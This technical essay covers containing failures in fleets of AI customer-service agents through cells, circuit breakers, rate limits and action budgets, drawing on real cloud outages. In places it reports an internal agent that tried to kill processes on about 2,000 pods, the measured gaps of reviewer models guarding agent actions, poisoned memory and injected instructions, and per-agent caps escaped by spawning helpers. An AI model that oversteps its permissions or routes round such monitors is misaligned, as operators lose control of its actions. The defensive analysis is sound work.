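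A control plane can also start an outage. On 30 July 2024, a routine update took servers in one cell of Kinesis, AWS's data-streaming service, out of use in turn. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Data Streams Service Event in Northern Virginia* explains that this cell had an unusually large number of small streams, and that its management system concentrated them on a few servers. Those servers' status reports became so large that they arrived late and delayed reports from other servers. The management system therefore treated healthy servers as failed and moved their work as well, which overloaded another component.

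The other Kinesis cells kept working, but the cell that failed served only AWS's own services, including its logging system, Lambda and the Redshift data warehouse, so customers of those services had trouble for almost seven hours. The same thing happened at Microsoft on 2 April 2026, when a fault in one US region interrupted Microsoft 365 in London, Tokyo and Singapore for just over an hour. Hicks and Collins, in *Why Localized Failures Go Global*, conclude that the reach of a failure depends on what relies on the faulty part, not on where that part is. In the shop, a cell whose agents approve refunds for all the others therefore has a blast radius of far more than 5%.

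Operators may also deliberately weaken the isolation between cells by automatically moving customers out of a failed cell. AWS's guide warns that cells "were not designed as failover domains". Failover adds load to the next cell, and if one customer's request broke the first cell, failover sends that request to the next cell too.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

An outage in AWS's Northern Virginia region began on the night of 19 October 2025 and lasted about 14 and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the software that manages DNS entries for DynamoDB, a database service. Programs use DNS to look up the network addresses of servers by name.

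A program called the Planner regularly writes a plan that lists the servers behind DynamoDB's name. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, run in separate zones and put the plans into effect. That night they interfered with one another:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, and then ran into unusual delays.
2. The Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them.
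3. The delayed Enactor, relying on its outdated check, replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor cleaned up old plans and deleted the one that was now in force.

This removed every address for DynamoDB in the region and left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair. AWS had three Enactors so that one could fail safely, but all three wrote to the same record.

From 11:48 PM Pacific time, programs could no longer make new connections to DynamoDB in the region. Many of AWS's own services depend on DynamoDB, so Lambda, the container services, sign-in and the call-centre service Connect returned errors, and EC2, which rents out virtual servers, could not start new ones. Servers already running stayed up, as expected under static stability. Customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could use those copies, though updates to and from Northern Virginia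 were delayed.

Other regions had few problems, and those AWS reports involved identity. Some customers could not log in to the management console in other regions. For about an hour and a half, IAM users in every region also could not query Redshift, because a defect made it call IAM in Northern Virginia. Customers who used local Redshift accounts were not affected.

AWS's support site switched to another region as planned but still locked out legitimate users. The site was designed to bypass a system that holds account data if that system stopped responding properly, but the system returned invalid answers instead of errors, so the site kept using it. An operator who plans to bypass a failed agent will have the same problem if the agent reports success.

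AWS restored DynamoDB's addresses at 2:25 AM, but EC2 did not fully recover until 1:50 PM. EC2's management software can start something on a physical server only if it holds a lease on that server, which is a registration it must keep renewing. Many leases had expired during the DynamoDB outage. When the software tried to renew them all, the work took so long that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. This was a metastable failure, because the timed-out attempts kept refilling the queue after DynamoDB had recovered. AWS had no set procedure for it. At 4:14 AM engineers began limiting new work and restarting the management servers, and by 5:28 AM all the leases were back.

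New virtual servers then had to wait for network settings, which were also backlogged. Some went into service before their settings arrived and failed health checks, even though nothing was wrong with them. The load balancers' automatic failover then removed healthy capacity, until engineers turned failover off at 9:36 AM. AWS has since decided to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove during failover.

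### What cells of agents must not share

Separate databases aren't enough to turn the shop's groups of 50 agents into cells. *Airlock* (2026) points out that one agent's faulty output can spread through shared data without any other agent exceeding its permissions. It gives an example from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents used shared credentials for a package repository as a message board. Stopping the faulty agent doesn't help agents that have already read its output.

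| Resource | What can happen if cells share it | What each cell needs |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | One stolen key opens all customers' records, and cancelling it stops all 20 cells | Its own accounts, valid only for its own customers |
| Memory | Agents in every cell read one agent's false note | Its own store, closed to other cells |
| Task queues | One flood of tasks delays everyone | Its own queue with a maximum length |
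| Package sources | One bad software package reaches every cell, or agents leave files for one another | Its own read-only copy |
| Network exits | An outside service that blocks one misbehaving agent's address blocks the fleet | Its own address and list of permitted sites |
| Spending accounts | One runaway cell uses up the whole budget | Its own account and limit |
| Model endpoint | One cell's retries use up the fleet's quota | Its own key and quota |

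Memory needs particular care because a poisoned entry can survive a restart and reinfect the cell when its agents read it again. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* compares such an entry to a back door that loads in every session, and advises operators to log each write to memory as a security event.

Smaller bulkheads inside a cell can limit the damage further. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes coding agents that run each task in its own sandbox, with separate files, network limits and quotas, so that one task can't contaminate the next. Anthropic's Managed Agents, a hosted service launched in April 2026, keep credentials out of the sandbox, according to VentureBeat. Code that an agent runs there therefore has no credentials to leak to another cell. Tighter containment also reduces what an agent can do, according to *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*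 (2026). An agent limited to its own cell's records can't help a customer whose order is stored in another cell.

Cells also protect only some of the boundaries where isolation can fail. Jing and colleagues distinguish five, including the one between the user and the agent, which fails when an agent treats the content of a message as an instruction. Separate cells don't prevent this, and it can happen in all 20 at once if customers forward the same message.

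Cells can't isolate failures in the model itself if they all run the same one. Separate keys and quotas stop one cell from using up another's allowance, but the calls still go to the same provider, and an outage there stops them all. An operator can reduce this dependence by using a model that several cloud companies offer, or by running an open-weight model on 20 separate sets of machines. But every copy still has the same weights, so it misreads the same inputs, is vulnerable to the same phrases and tends to try the same workaround when a tool fails.

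### Cells against the five routes

Cells work best against overload and contact between agents, because both must cross from one cell to another to spread. Overload stays in one cell if the shop leaves that cell's customers waiting instead of moving them to another cell, and gives each cell a fixed share of the provider's quota. Contact is harder to rule out completely, because agents in different cells may still write to the same supplier or read the same public forum.

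Cells help contain a bad release only if the operator updates one cell at a time. They don't contain the failure of a dependency unless the operator has given each cell its own copy, which is easy for queues and databases but impractical for the model provider. Where cells must share something, static stability can at least delay the effects of an outage. Agents that can finish open cases with the data and credentials they already have will keep working through a short control-plane outage, but not through a model outage, because they need the model for every step.

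Even when all cells share the same flaw, they can contain a failure if the trigger reaches only some of them. AWS fixed the 2023 Lambda defect in every region, which suggests that it was present well beyond the cell that failed, but only that cell had grown large enough to trigger it. After the DynamoDB outage, AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide, so other regions probably had the same defect, but the timing that triggered it occurred in only one.

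But an agent's triggers are often words, which can reach every cell at once. In the marketing campaign example, the double refunds would spread across all 20 cells, about 15 in each, and the total would be the same as without cells.

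## Circuit breakers

Cells limit how many customers a failure can reach, but a failing cell can keep doing damage until something stops it. A circuit breaker stops it automatically. The breaker sits between a caller and the thing it calls, such as an agent and its refund tool. Engineers usually credit the idea to Michael Nygard's book *Release It!*, though AWS engineer Marc Brooker isn't sure it started there (*Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, 2022).

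### How a breaker works

A breaker has three states. While it is closed, calls go through and the breaker records which ones fail. If the failures within a set period, called the failure window, reach a threshold, the breaker opens and rejects every call at once. After a waiting time it becomes half-open and lets one or more test calls through. If they succeed, it closes again. If they fail, it opens for another waiting period. (The names come from electricity, where current flows only through a closed switch.)

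*AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations*, part of AWS's guidance on AI agents, gives example settings for a circuit breaker. The breaker opens when half the calls in a 60-second window fail, or after five timeouts in a row, and it tests the tool again after 30 seconds. Suppose each cell in the example shop has one such breaker between its 50 agents and the payment service. The cell makes 90 refund calls a minute, and each call waits up to ten seconds for an answer. At noon the payment service stops answering for two minutes.

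| Time | State of the breaker | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | Closed | The payment service stops answering |
| 12:00:13 | Opens | The fifth call in a row times out |
| 12:00:43 | Half-open | One test call goes through, and the breaker rejects the others |
| 12:00:53 | Opens | The test call times out |
| 12:01:23 | Half-open | A second test call goes through |
| 12:01:33 | Opens | The second test call times out |
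| 12:02:00 | Open | The payment service recovers |
| 12:02:03 | Half-open, then closed | A third test call succeeds |

The cell makes about 20 calls before the breaker opens, and two failed tests bring the total to 22. Without a breaker, it would have made 180 calls, not counting retries, and about 15 of its 50 agents would have been waiting for an answer at any moment. Shopify describes the same effect on its web servers, where waiting for timeouts cut one worker's rate from 5 requests per second to 0.5.

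The timeout rule acts faster here than the percentage rule, which would have needed about 35 seconds because the window still contained successful calls from before noon. But the timeout rule also trips by accident more easily. If 10% of calls time out independently, five consecutive timeouts occur about once in 111,000 calls, which is every 21 hours in one cell and about once an hour somewhere in the fleet.

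Percentages can mislead when traffic is low, since one failed call at 4 in the morning may be 100% of that minute's calls. An engineer at the betting company DraftKings, in Datadog's *How DraftKings Solves the Microservices Murder Mystery With Circuit Breakers*, recalls learning "the hard way" to require a minimum number of calls before a breaker may open. The operator also has to decide which errors count. *Circuit Breaker*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, notes that some errors are normal. For example, a payment service is working correctly when it refuses to refund the same order twice.

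Closing a breaker too early can overload a service that has only just recovered. TChannel's *Circuit Breaking* describes a design that sends one test call a second and closes the breaker only if all of them succeed over five windows, instead of relying on the single test above.

An agent can also choose its next step based on the rejection. PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, opens a tool's breaker after five failures in a row and returns a message that the breaker is open, with a suggestion to wait 60 seconds. The agent may wait, or it may offer store credit instead, so the shop also needs a breaker or a limit on the store credit tool.

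### Brooker's objection

Large services often fail only in part, and a breaker can make the failure worse. Brooker gives the example of a database split into three parts by the first letter of customers' names. Suppose the part for A to H is overloaded while the other two keep working. A breaker in front of the whole database doesn't help if it stays closed, and if it opens, it also cuts off customers whose parts were working. Brooker concludes that breakers "are designed to turn partial failures into complete failures", which defeats the purpose of cells.

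Changing the threshold doesn't solve this. Suppose the shop's payment company also runs 20 cells and one fails, causing 5% of refunds to fail. A breaker set to open at a 50% failure rate stays closed. The example in Heroku's *Improved production stability with circuit breakers* opens at 5% and would block the 95% of refunds that still worked.

The usual reply to Brooker's objection is to give each cell or dependency its own breaker, which blocks only the calls likely to fail. Having no breaker can also turn a partial failure into a complete one. In an example from HubSpot's *Building a robust system using the circuit breaker pattern*, requests to a dead part of a database tie up all of a web server's workers, so users of the healthy part get errors too. The objection is therefore strongest against breakers that cover too much.

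However, the caller must know which part each call will reach. Brooker argues that callers mostly don't know this and mostly shouldn't, because knowing it ties them to another system's internal design. WunderGraph, whose software routes requests between services, gives every web address its own breaker. That works if the parts have different addresses, but it wouldn't separate Aaron from Tracy if both their records came from the same address. The shop can easily give each of its own 20 databases a breaker, but it can do the same for the payment company's cells only if the company reveals which cell handles which customer.

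Narrower breakers also have less data. *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* (Brooker, 2022) simulates 100 callers, each with its own breaker. The breakers blocked only retries, to avoid cutting off the healthy parts of the service. They began to trip at about half the intended failure rate, because each one estimated that rate from its own small sample. When the same traffic was spread over 1,000 callers, the breakers again tripped too early and lost much of the benefit of retrying. One breaker per agent is therefore a poor choice even for ordinary faults. One for each cell and dependency is better, because a cell makes enough refund calls to reveal a complete outage within seconds.

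### Counting effects instead of errors

All of these breakers count failed calls, but a mistaken agent's calls usually succeed. If an agent issues the same refund twice, the breaker records two successes. A breaker for agents therefore also has to count the actions agents take, such as refunds. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* describes error rates and response times as "necessary but not sufficient" for agents.

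**Deletions.** The breaker should count deleted items, not commands, since one command can delete thousands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal agent that tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. A model that reviews commands blocked them before they ran, but a breaker that waited for five such commands would have opened far too late. Legitimate clean-ups, such as a yearly purge of old accounts, can also trip the breaker, so staff need a way to raise the limit for a planned job.

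**Transfers** include money, emails and customer records that leave the shop. A product recall can multiply the number of refunds in an hour even when the agents are working correctly, and a breaker that counts refunds would stop them when customers most need them. A safer breaker counts only refunds that bring the total refunded on an order above its price, which a recall doesn't make more common. This breaker needs a record of earlier refunds, because a second refund on the same order looks normal by itself. *PROACT-Agent* (2026) describes a similar weakness in software that checks agents step by step and labels a step safe even after an earlier unsafe one. It proposes judging each step on the whole history.

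**Spending.** AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends cost limits for each cycle of the agent's loop, each task and each day. Software outside the loop should check these limits before every call, so that a manipulated prompt can't bypass them. A difficult task can exceed its limit for legitimate reasons, so AWS suggests slowing agents down as the daily budget runs out and reserving hard cutoffs for individual runaway sessions.

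**Repeated steps.** An agent that repeatedly makes the same call is probably stuck. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) notes that the main agent frameworks already offer limits on turns, time and retries, but that a loop can continue indefinitely if no limit covers it. Even a 50-step limit lets a stuck agent continue until step 50. The blog post *Agent Circuit Breakers* (tianpan.co, 2026) suggests comparing each call and its inputs with recent ones, and gives the example of an agent that reads the same file five times in seven steps. This breaker would wrongly stop an agent that checks every minute whether a parcel has arrived, and would miss a stuck agent that changes one word in each attempt.

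**Reversals by users.** The breaker counts how often customers or staff undo what an agent did. This measures mistakes almost directly, but the data arrives late, and few customers will report a mistake in their favor, such as a double refund. People also reverse actions because they have changed their minds, and how often they do so depends on the kind of decision. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission requests, so one threshold would not suit both.

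**Permission requests.** Anthropic and OpenAI have built breakers of this kind into their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. A separate model reviews risky actions, and the breaker counts the model's refusals. Codex ends the current turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that Claude Code stops and asks a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If nobody is available to ask, the program shuts down.

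False trips in these products come from the reviewer's mistakes. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real actions, its reviewer wrongly refused 0.4% of the harmless ones. If such mistakes are independent, three in a row will happen about once in 16 million tries. But 20 will accumulate after about 5,000 harmless actions, so a very long session may stop unnecessarily. OpenAI's limit of ten in 50 avoids this because old refusals drop out of the count.

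In the same tests, the reviewer also allowed 17% of 52 actions in which a real agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In a later Anthropic study with 1,053 paid testers, it blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while the testers caught 13.6%. Anthropic was testing its own product, and these figures measure the reviewer, not the breaker that counts its refusals. A breaker on permission requests also can't catch actions that need no permission. If the shop lets its agents issue refunds freely, a double refund produces no refusal for the breaker to count.

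AWS recommends measuring an agent's normal behaviour for two to four weeks before setting thresholds, and then updating them regularly. This should prevent many false trips, but two weeks of data from October are of little use for judging refunds after Christmas. Regular updates can also hide a fault that grows slowly, because each week's slightly worse behaviour becomes part of the baseline.

### One breaker or a thousand

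Suppose a shared flaw makes every action of every agent harmful, and each breaker recognises every harmful action and opens at the fifth. If each of the shop's 1,000 agents has its own breaker, the fleet takes 5,000 harmful actions by the time the last breaker opens. If a single breaker counts harmful actions across all the agents, it opens after five.

Most real flaws will be milder, and separate breakers can do even worse against them. In the marketing campaign example, about 300 agents each issue one double refund, so no separate breaker opens and all the double refunds go through.

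| Breakers that open at five | Harmful actions if every action is harmful | Double refunds in the marketing example |
|---|---|---|
| One for each agent | 5,000 | about 300 |
| One for each cell | 100 | about 100 |
| One for the fleet | 5 | 5 |

These figures leave out the actions already under way when a breaker opens. The fleet takes 100 actions a second, so if a pooled breaker needs d seconds to stop every agent, the worst case is

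5 + 100 × d harmful actions.

With a delay of two seconds that comes to 205. With a delay of 50 seconds it is 5,005, and pooling has gained nothing.

Stopping an agent may not stop its last action. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) tested current agent frameworks and found that some tool actions took effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled or timed out. The breaker should therefore be at the tool. The refund service can then refuse new requests even from agents that have not yet received the signal to stop.

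The drawback of pooling is that a false trip stops every agent that shares the breaker. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's own coding agents, 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. At that rate, the shop's 6,000 actions a minute would produce about four refusals a minute on a normal day, and a pooled breaker set to open at five in a minute would trip in about 41% of minutes.

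The shop could set the threshold at 17 a minute. Random variation alone would reach that only about once a year, if refusals are independent and the breaker counts each minute separately. The higher threshold would add little harm if the flaw is severe, because 17 harmful actions is far fewer than 5,000. But a flaw that added five refusals a minute would last 74 minutes on average before the breaker opened, and would cause about 370 harmful actions. A second breaker that counts refusals by the hour would catch such a flaw sooner.

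Events that affect all agents at once, such as a product recall, are a bigger risk than random variation. If staff take ten minutes to recognise a false trip of the whole fleet, 60,000 actions go undone. Someone who discovers a message that reliably makes agents refuse could also stop the fleet on purpose.

A pooled breaker is a shared dependency. Heroku's version keeps its count in Redis, a database that many servers can read at once. If the shop's 20 cells all rely on one such database and it fails, the shop must either stop every agent or let them all continue without the pooled breaker. For refunds, it would be reasonable to fall back on separate breakers in each cell, which allow about 100 harmful actions in total instead of five.

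The operator can reduce false trips by requiring evidence from several places. Lightrun's *OPTION/PROPOSAL*, a design for a breaker shared between servers, discusses a quorum, so that one server's trouble would not be enough to stop the others. The shop could require double refunds from at least three cells before it stops refunds everywhere. One customer with a strange order would then affect only one cell. The rule would hardly delay the response to a shared flaw, because five double refunds scattered at random over 20 cells fall in three or more of them 99.8% of the time.

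Blocking as little as possible also helps. If the pooled breaker stops only refunds, a false trip delays refunds while the agents continue to answer questions and track parcels.

### Recommendations and measurements

AWS calls automatic cutoffs "the single most effective control" for preventing cascading failure among agents, but gives no measurements to support this. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* adds a procedure for an agent that behaves abnormally. Software saves a copy of the agent's memory and pending work, cancels its credentials so that no one can restart it with the same access, and signals dependent systems to open their own breakers. More than one person should approve the agent's return to service.

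AWS aims to isolate an agent "within minutes". This may be fast enough for one agent, which takes six actions a minute, but if all 1,000 have the same flaw, they take 6,000 in the first minute, more than the 5,000 that separate breakers would allow. A fleet operator should block the harmful action before saving the evidence.

Cascading failures are eighth on the list of the ten main risks for AI agents that the security organisation OWASP published in December 2025. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 risks in agentic AI* describes this risk as a single fault that spreads across agents, tools and workflows. Aikido, a security company, lists the countermeasures as isolation, rate limits, circuit breakers and testing plans before deployment. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08*, which also advertises a circuit breaker product, places the breakers between the agent that plans and the agent that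 carries out the plan. More than 100 security researchers and practitioners contributed to the list, according to OWASP (2025), so it has broad expert support, but this doesn't show how well breakers work.

The measured results mostly concern faults that spread from one agent to another, not flaws that all the agents share. *Airlock* records which agents have used which data and, after an alert, blocks only the work that depends on the faulty output. Its tests included 1,832 runs on a testbed and 161 with physical smart-home devices, and in the main tests it blocked every faulty action after the alert. This approach would make false trips much less disruptive, because unrelated agents keep working. But it needs something else to raise the alert, and tracing data between agents wouldn't find those that have the same flaw but have never exchanged data.

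*OrchestraBench* (2026) tested whether a model could stop a wrong value from passing down a chain of agents. In seven-step chains, the error spread about 5.5 times as far with simpler methods as with the model. But the model was given the correct earlier value, and the paper attributes most of the improvement to that. The shop's payment records are a comparable source of truth because they show what each customer paid. A breaker that compares refunds with those records should be more reliable than one that asks a model whether a refund looks right, especially if that model made the mistake.

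### Where breakers help

Breakers work best against overload, which engineers designed them to handle. In the earlier example of a permission service kept overloaded by retries, 84% of attempts failed, enough to open a breaker set at 50%. The open breaker would let only test calls through, so the service could clear its queue and then handle normal demand again. The breakers in the 20 cells should close one at a time, as with restarting cells after an outage.

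When a shared dependency fails, a breaker keeps agents from waiting for it but can't do the dependency's work. AWS's *AGENTREL01-BP02 Establish modular, fault-isolated layers* suggests switching to another model if the first fails. The second model should come from a different provider, since one provider's models can fail together. If the dependency keeps responding but returns false information, only a breaker that counts effects can open.

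Breakers between agents can limit failures that spread through contact. *Recursive Governance* (2026) simulates 17 agents, and when one fails, breakers block the six that depend on it directly or indirectly. That number comes from the paper's map of which agents depend on which, so a real fleet would need an equally complete map, including shared notebooks and forums.

A faulty release or a triggered flaw can affect all the agents at once. To catch this, the breaker has to count the right effect and pool the evidence across agents. It should also be separate from the harness, since a bad release could otherwise disable the breaker too. Even then, it opens only after some harm has occurred, and only if the harm shows up in something it counts. If the shop's agents start wrongly telling customers that their warranty has expired, every breaker stays closed because there are no extra refunds,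 deletions or refusals to count.

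## Load shedding, rate limits and action budgets

Unlike a circuit breaker, a limit on volume applies from the first minute and needs no evidence that anything is wrong. Engineers use such limits to protect servers from overload, and operators can also use them to bound the harm a fleet of agents can do.

### Refusing work early

In *Using load shedding to avoid overload*, AWS engineer David Yanacek distinguishes throughput, the number of requests sent to a server each second, from goodput, the number it answers correctly and soon enough for the client to use. On a lightly loaded server the two are equal. Once the server is saturated, requests compete for processor time and locks, and goodput falls because more answers arrive after clients have stopped waiting.

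The permission service in the earlier example could approve 125 actions a second but managed only 50 when retries raised its load to 314 requests a second. Load shedding would help if refusing a request took much less work than approving one. If a refusal takes a tenth of the work, the service can approve about 104 actions a second under that load, just above the 100 that customers need, and it recovers. If a refusal takes 30% of the work, the service approves only 44 and stays overloaded. Yanacek warns that a stray log statement can add a lot of work to each refusal, and recommends checking for this by testing a service far past its breaking point.

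Queues need limits too. If 2,000 requests are waiting at the permission service, a new one waits 16 seconds, which is too long for a harness that times out after ten. A limit of 500 requests keeps the wait to four seconds. Amazon also discards requests that have waited too long, and its clients can attach a deadline that each service passes on to the next. For agents, deadlines prevent mistakes as well as wasted work. Without a deadline, a refund request may sit in a queue until the agent stops waiting and offers store credit instead, and the payment service may later issue the refund too.

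The choice of which requests to refuse also matters. If the model provider refuses a random 10% of calls and nobody retries, only 1.5% of tasks that need 40 calls will finish. If the shop turns away 10% of new tasks instead, the other 90% can finish. Yanacek advises services to favour requests that complete work over requests that start it.

*Handling Overload*, a chapter of Google's *Site Reliability Engineering*, describes four priority classes. The last column shows how the shop could use them.

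| Class | Google's use | Possible use in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| CRITICAL_PLUS | Requests whose failure would seriously affect users | Staff reversing mistaken refunds |
| CRITICAL | The default for live services | Agents answering customers |
| SHEDDABLE_PLUS | Batch jobs that can retry minutes or hours later | Nightly case summaries |
| SHEDDABLE | Work that can often fail, and sometimes stop completely | Trying out new reply templates |

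When a customer exceeds its quota at Google, a server rejects requests in one priority class only if it is already rejecting all requests in lower classes. Google's software also copies a request's class to any further requests it triggers, so a nightly summary stays low priority all the way to the database. In an agent fleet, the harness should set the class, because an agent that sets its own class may mark every request as critical.

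### Holding requests back at the client

Refusals always cost the server something, and for a simple lookup in memory they cost almost as much as an answer. Google therefore also has clients hold requests back. Each client counts its requests and the server's acceptances over the last two minutes, and rejects new requests locally with this probability:

reject probability = max(0, (requests − K × accepts) / (requests + 1))

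The count of requests includes those the client rejected itself. K sets how far requests may exceed acceptances before the client starts to hold back. With 1,000 requests, 300 acceptances and K = 2, the probability is

(1,000 − 2 × 300) / (1,000 + 1) = 400 / 1,001, or about 0.40.

The client then sends about 600 of its next 1,000 requests. If the server's capacity hasn't changed, it accepts 300 and refuses 300. With K = 1.1, the client would send only about 330 and the server would refuse 30. Google usually prefers K = 2, because the extra requests let clients detect sooner that a server has recovered. Even if the server accepts nothing, the "+ 1" keeps the probability just below 1, so the client still sends an occasional request to test the server.

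This method avoids part of Brooker's objection to circuit breakers because it reacts gradually. If one of the payment company's 20 cells fails and the client counts the failed 5% of refunds as not accepted, the formula gives zero for K = 2, so the other 95% continue.

Google cautions that the method may not work well for clients that send few requests, such as a single agent, which sends 12 in two minutes. If the server accepts 60% of requests, no client should hold back at K = 2, but about 16% of agents will by chance have fewer than half of their requests accepted. The shop should keep one count per cell, because each cell sends 600 requests in the same window.

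### Retry budgets and random delays

A retry budget limits retries to a share of a client's traffic. Google allows three attempts per request and requires retries to stay below 10% of each client's requests. When a server is refusing most requests, the three-attempt limit alone would let the load nearly triple, while the 10% budget holds it to about 1.1 times normal. Google also allows retries only from the layer directly above an overloaded service. Even if three layers retried, each with a 10% budget, they would multiply the load by about 1.3, compared with 64 in the earlier example.

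Brooker describes a version in which each success adds a tenth of a token to a bucket and each retry uses a whole token, so fewer retries are possible when fewer requests succeed.

A retry budget must fit within the service's spare capacity. With a 10% budget, the permission service would get at most about 110 requests a second, below its limit of 125, so it would recover. *Retry Budgets* (Oliver, 2016) gives the default in Finagle, a networking library from Twitter, as 20% of requests plus a minimum of 10 retries a second. One such budget for the whole fleet would allow 130 requests a second, enough to keep the service overloaded. If each agent had its own budget, it would never limit retries, since an agent that takes six actions a minute never comes close to 10 retries a second.

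GitHub, which hosts software projects, had an outage of 7 hours and 47 minutes on 17 August 2026, when traffic reached a new peak and a component in one data centre failed to scale. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) says that errors in its Copilot coding services set off a retry loop in client software, which engineers had to stop before they could safely restore traffic. The newsletter Main Branch reports that traffic rose roughly tenfold, from 7,000–9,000 requests a second to 70,000–100,000. GitHub has since begun applying retry limits, retry budgets and variable timeouts across its services.

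Clients should also wait longer after each failure (backoff) and add a random delay (jitter). If a fault interrupts all 1,000 agents and each retries ten seconds later, the permission service receives 1,000 requests at once. If each instead waits a random time of up to 20 seconds, the service receives about 50 requests a second.

Brooker (2022) points out that with many independent clients, backoff only postpones the load, because new clients keep arriving even when others have backed off. Backoff does reduce the load from a limited number of clients that each send one request at a time, as the shop's agents do. But customers keep arriving, so their cases pile up in the shop's own queue.

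The harness also has to distinguish rate-limit errors from spending-cap errors, or it could keep retrying for weeks. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a request that exceeds a rate limit gets an error that usually includes the number of seconds to wait. An organisation that reaches its monthly spending cap gets the same type of error without a waiting time, and every retry fails until the next month unless the organisation gets a higher cap.

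### Budgets for actions

Anthropic's rate limits use a token bucket. Each request takes tokens from the bucket, which refills at a steady rate up to a fixed size. If the bucket holds up to b tokens and gains r per minute, clients can use at most b + r × t tokens in t minutes, so b limits the largest burst and r limits the long-run average rate.

An action budget applies the same rule to consequential actions. At six actions per agent per minute, the example fleet can take 60,000 actions in ten minutes. If each agent is capped at one per minute and can't save up unused actions, the fleet can take 10,000. As long as the tool enforces the cap, this limit holds whether the cause is a bad prompt, a flaw in the model or a stolen password, even if nobody has recognised the problem yet.

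But this cap blocks 5,000 actions a minute even when nothing is wrong, or 216 million in a 30-day month. If the fleet had one ten-minute failure a month in which every action was harmful, the cap would prevent 50,000 harmful actions. It would be worth having only if a harmful action did more than 4,320 times as much damage as a normal one did good.

Separate caps for each kind of action cost less, but they can miss errors that barely change the number of actions. Each cell normally makes 90 refund calls a minute, so a cap on refunds has to be higher, perhaps 120. If a flaw sends all 90 refunds to the wrong customers, the cap won't stop them. It also wouldn't catch the 300 double refunds from the marketing campaign. Even if they all came within ten minutes, they would add less than 2% to the 18,000 refunds the fleet usually makes in that time.

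Caps are therefore most useful for actions that are dangerous and normally rare. Without a cap, the fleet could close 20 customer accounts in a fifth of a second. If the shop normally closes about ten a day, a fleet-wide budget of 20 a day would rarely block a legitimate closure, and any flaw could cause at most 20 closures a day.

Operators already use such limits on ordinary automation. After two incidents, GitHub (2025) temporarily blocked all operations that drop a database column, which amounts to a budget of zero for that action. After its October 2025 outage, AWS also planned a limit for its load balancers, a "velocity control" (quoted in InfoQ, 2025).

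### Why a cap per agent does not bound the fleet

A per-agent cap limits the fleet only if the number of agents is fixed. If the shop doubles its fleet for the holidays, the most harm a shared flaw can do in ten minutes doubles too. Agents may also launch helpers, and if each helper gets its own allowance, the cap does little to limit the fleet as a whole.

Current products limit helpers in different ways. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes the limits in Claude Code, OpenAI's *Subagents* describes those in Codex as of May 2026, and OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* describes those in OpenClaw, another agent program. mcp.directory's *Running Claude Code agents in parallel* gives the limits for Claude Code workflows, which are scripts that launch many agents.

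| Product | Default limit on agents running at once | Layers of helpers | Limit on the total launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 6 per session | 1 | None listed |
| Claude Code | 20 helpers per session | 3 | None |
| Claude Code workflows | 16 per run | Not given | 1,000 per run |
| OpenClaw | 5 helpers per agent | 5 | None listed |

OpenClaw's limit looks strict but applies separately to each agent, including the helpers. One main agent could have 5 helpers, each with 5 of its own, and so on for five layers:

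5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 helpers at once.

If each agent were capped at one action a minute, that main agent and its helpers could together take 3,906 actions a minute. Claude Code limits how many helpers can run at once across the whole session, so adding layers doesn't raise the limit, although there are exceptions, such as helpers that resume after finishing. But 1,000 sessions could still have 20,000 helpers running at once. Because there is no limit on the total number launched, a session whose helpers each finish in a minute could launch 1,200 in an hour.

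The model provider's limits would usually stop such growth sooner. Anthropic's standard limits for Claude Opus 5.5 allow a whole organisation between 4,000 and 13,000 requests a minute. But most models have separate limits, so a fleet that switches models when it reaches one limit gets a second allowance. The limits also count requests and text, not the effects of the agents' actions.

A fleet-wide action budget avoids these problems. If all agents and helpers draw on one bucket that refills at 1,000 actions a minute, the fleet can take about 10,000 actions in ten minutes, regardless of its size.

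### Who goes without

A shared budget lets one cell use up the actions that others need. Suppose the shop sets a fleet-wide budget of 6,600 actions a minute, 10% above normal, and serves requests in order of arrival. Agents in one cell get stuck in a loop, launch helpers and request 24,000 actions a minute, while the other 19 cells request their usual 5,700. The budget covers only 22% of these requests, so the healthy cells lose 78% of their work. Without the budget, the runaway cell might not have affected them.

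The remedy is to give each cell its own limit within the fleet-wide one. With a limit of 400 actions a minute per cell, the runaway cell gets 400 and the others get all 5,700 they need. The cell limits add up to 8,000, more than the fleet-wide limit of 6,600. This is fine as long as the cells rarely peak together. If a shared flaw pushes them all up at once, the fleet-wide limit still applies. Google sets quotas this way. In its example, a service has 10,000 processors, and the quotas of its four largest customers total 13,000.

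Anthropic's customers can do the same by dividing their organisation into workspaces with separate limits, so the shop could give each cell its own workspace. Separate limits matter most for spending. Anthropic caps its highest standard tier at $200,000 a month, and an organisation that reaches the cap loses access until the next month unless it gets a higher cap. A runaway cell could stop all 20 cells for weeks. A spending limit on each workspace, which Mistral also offers (*Usage limits*), would stop only the runaway cell. That cell could still spend its whole monthly limit in a day, so the shop also needs a daily or hourly limit.

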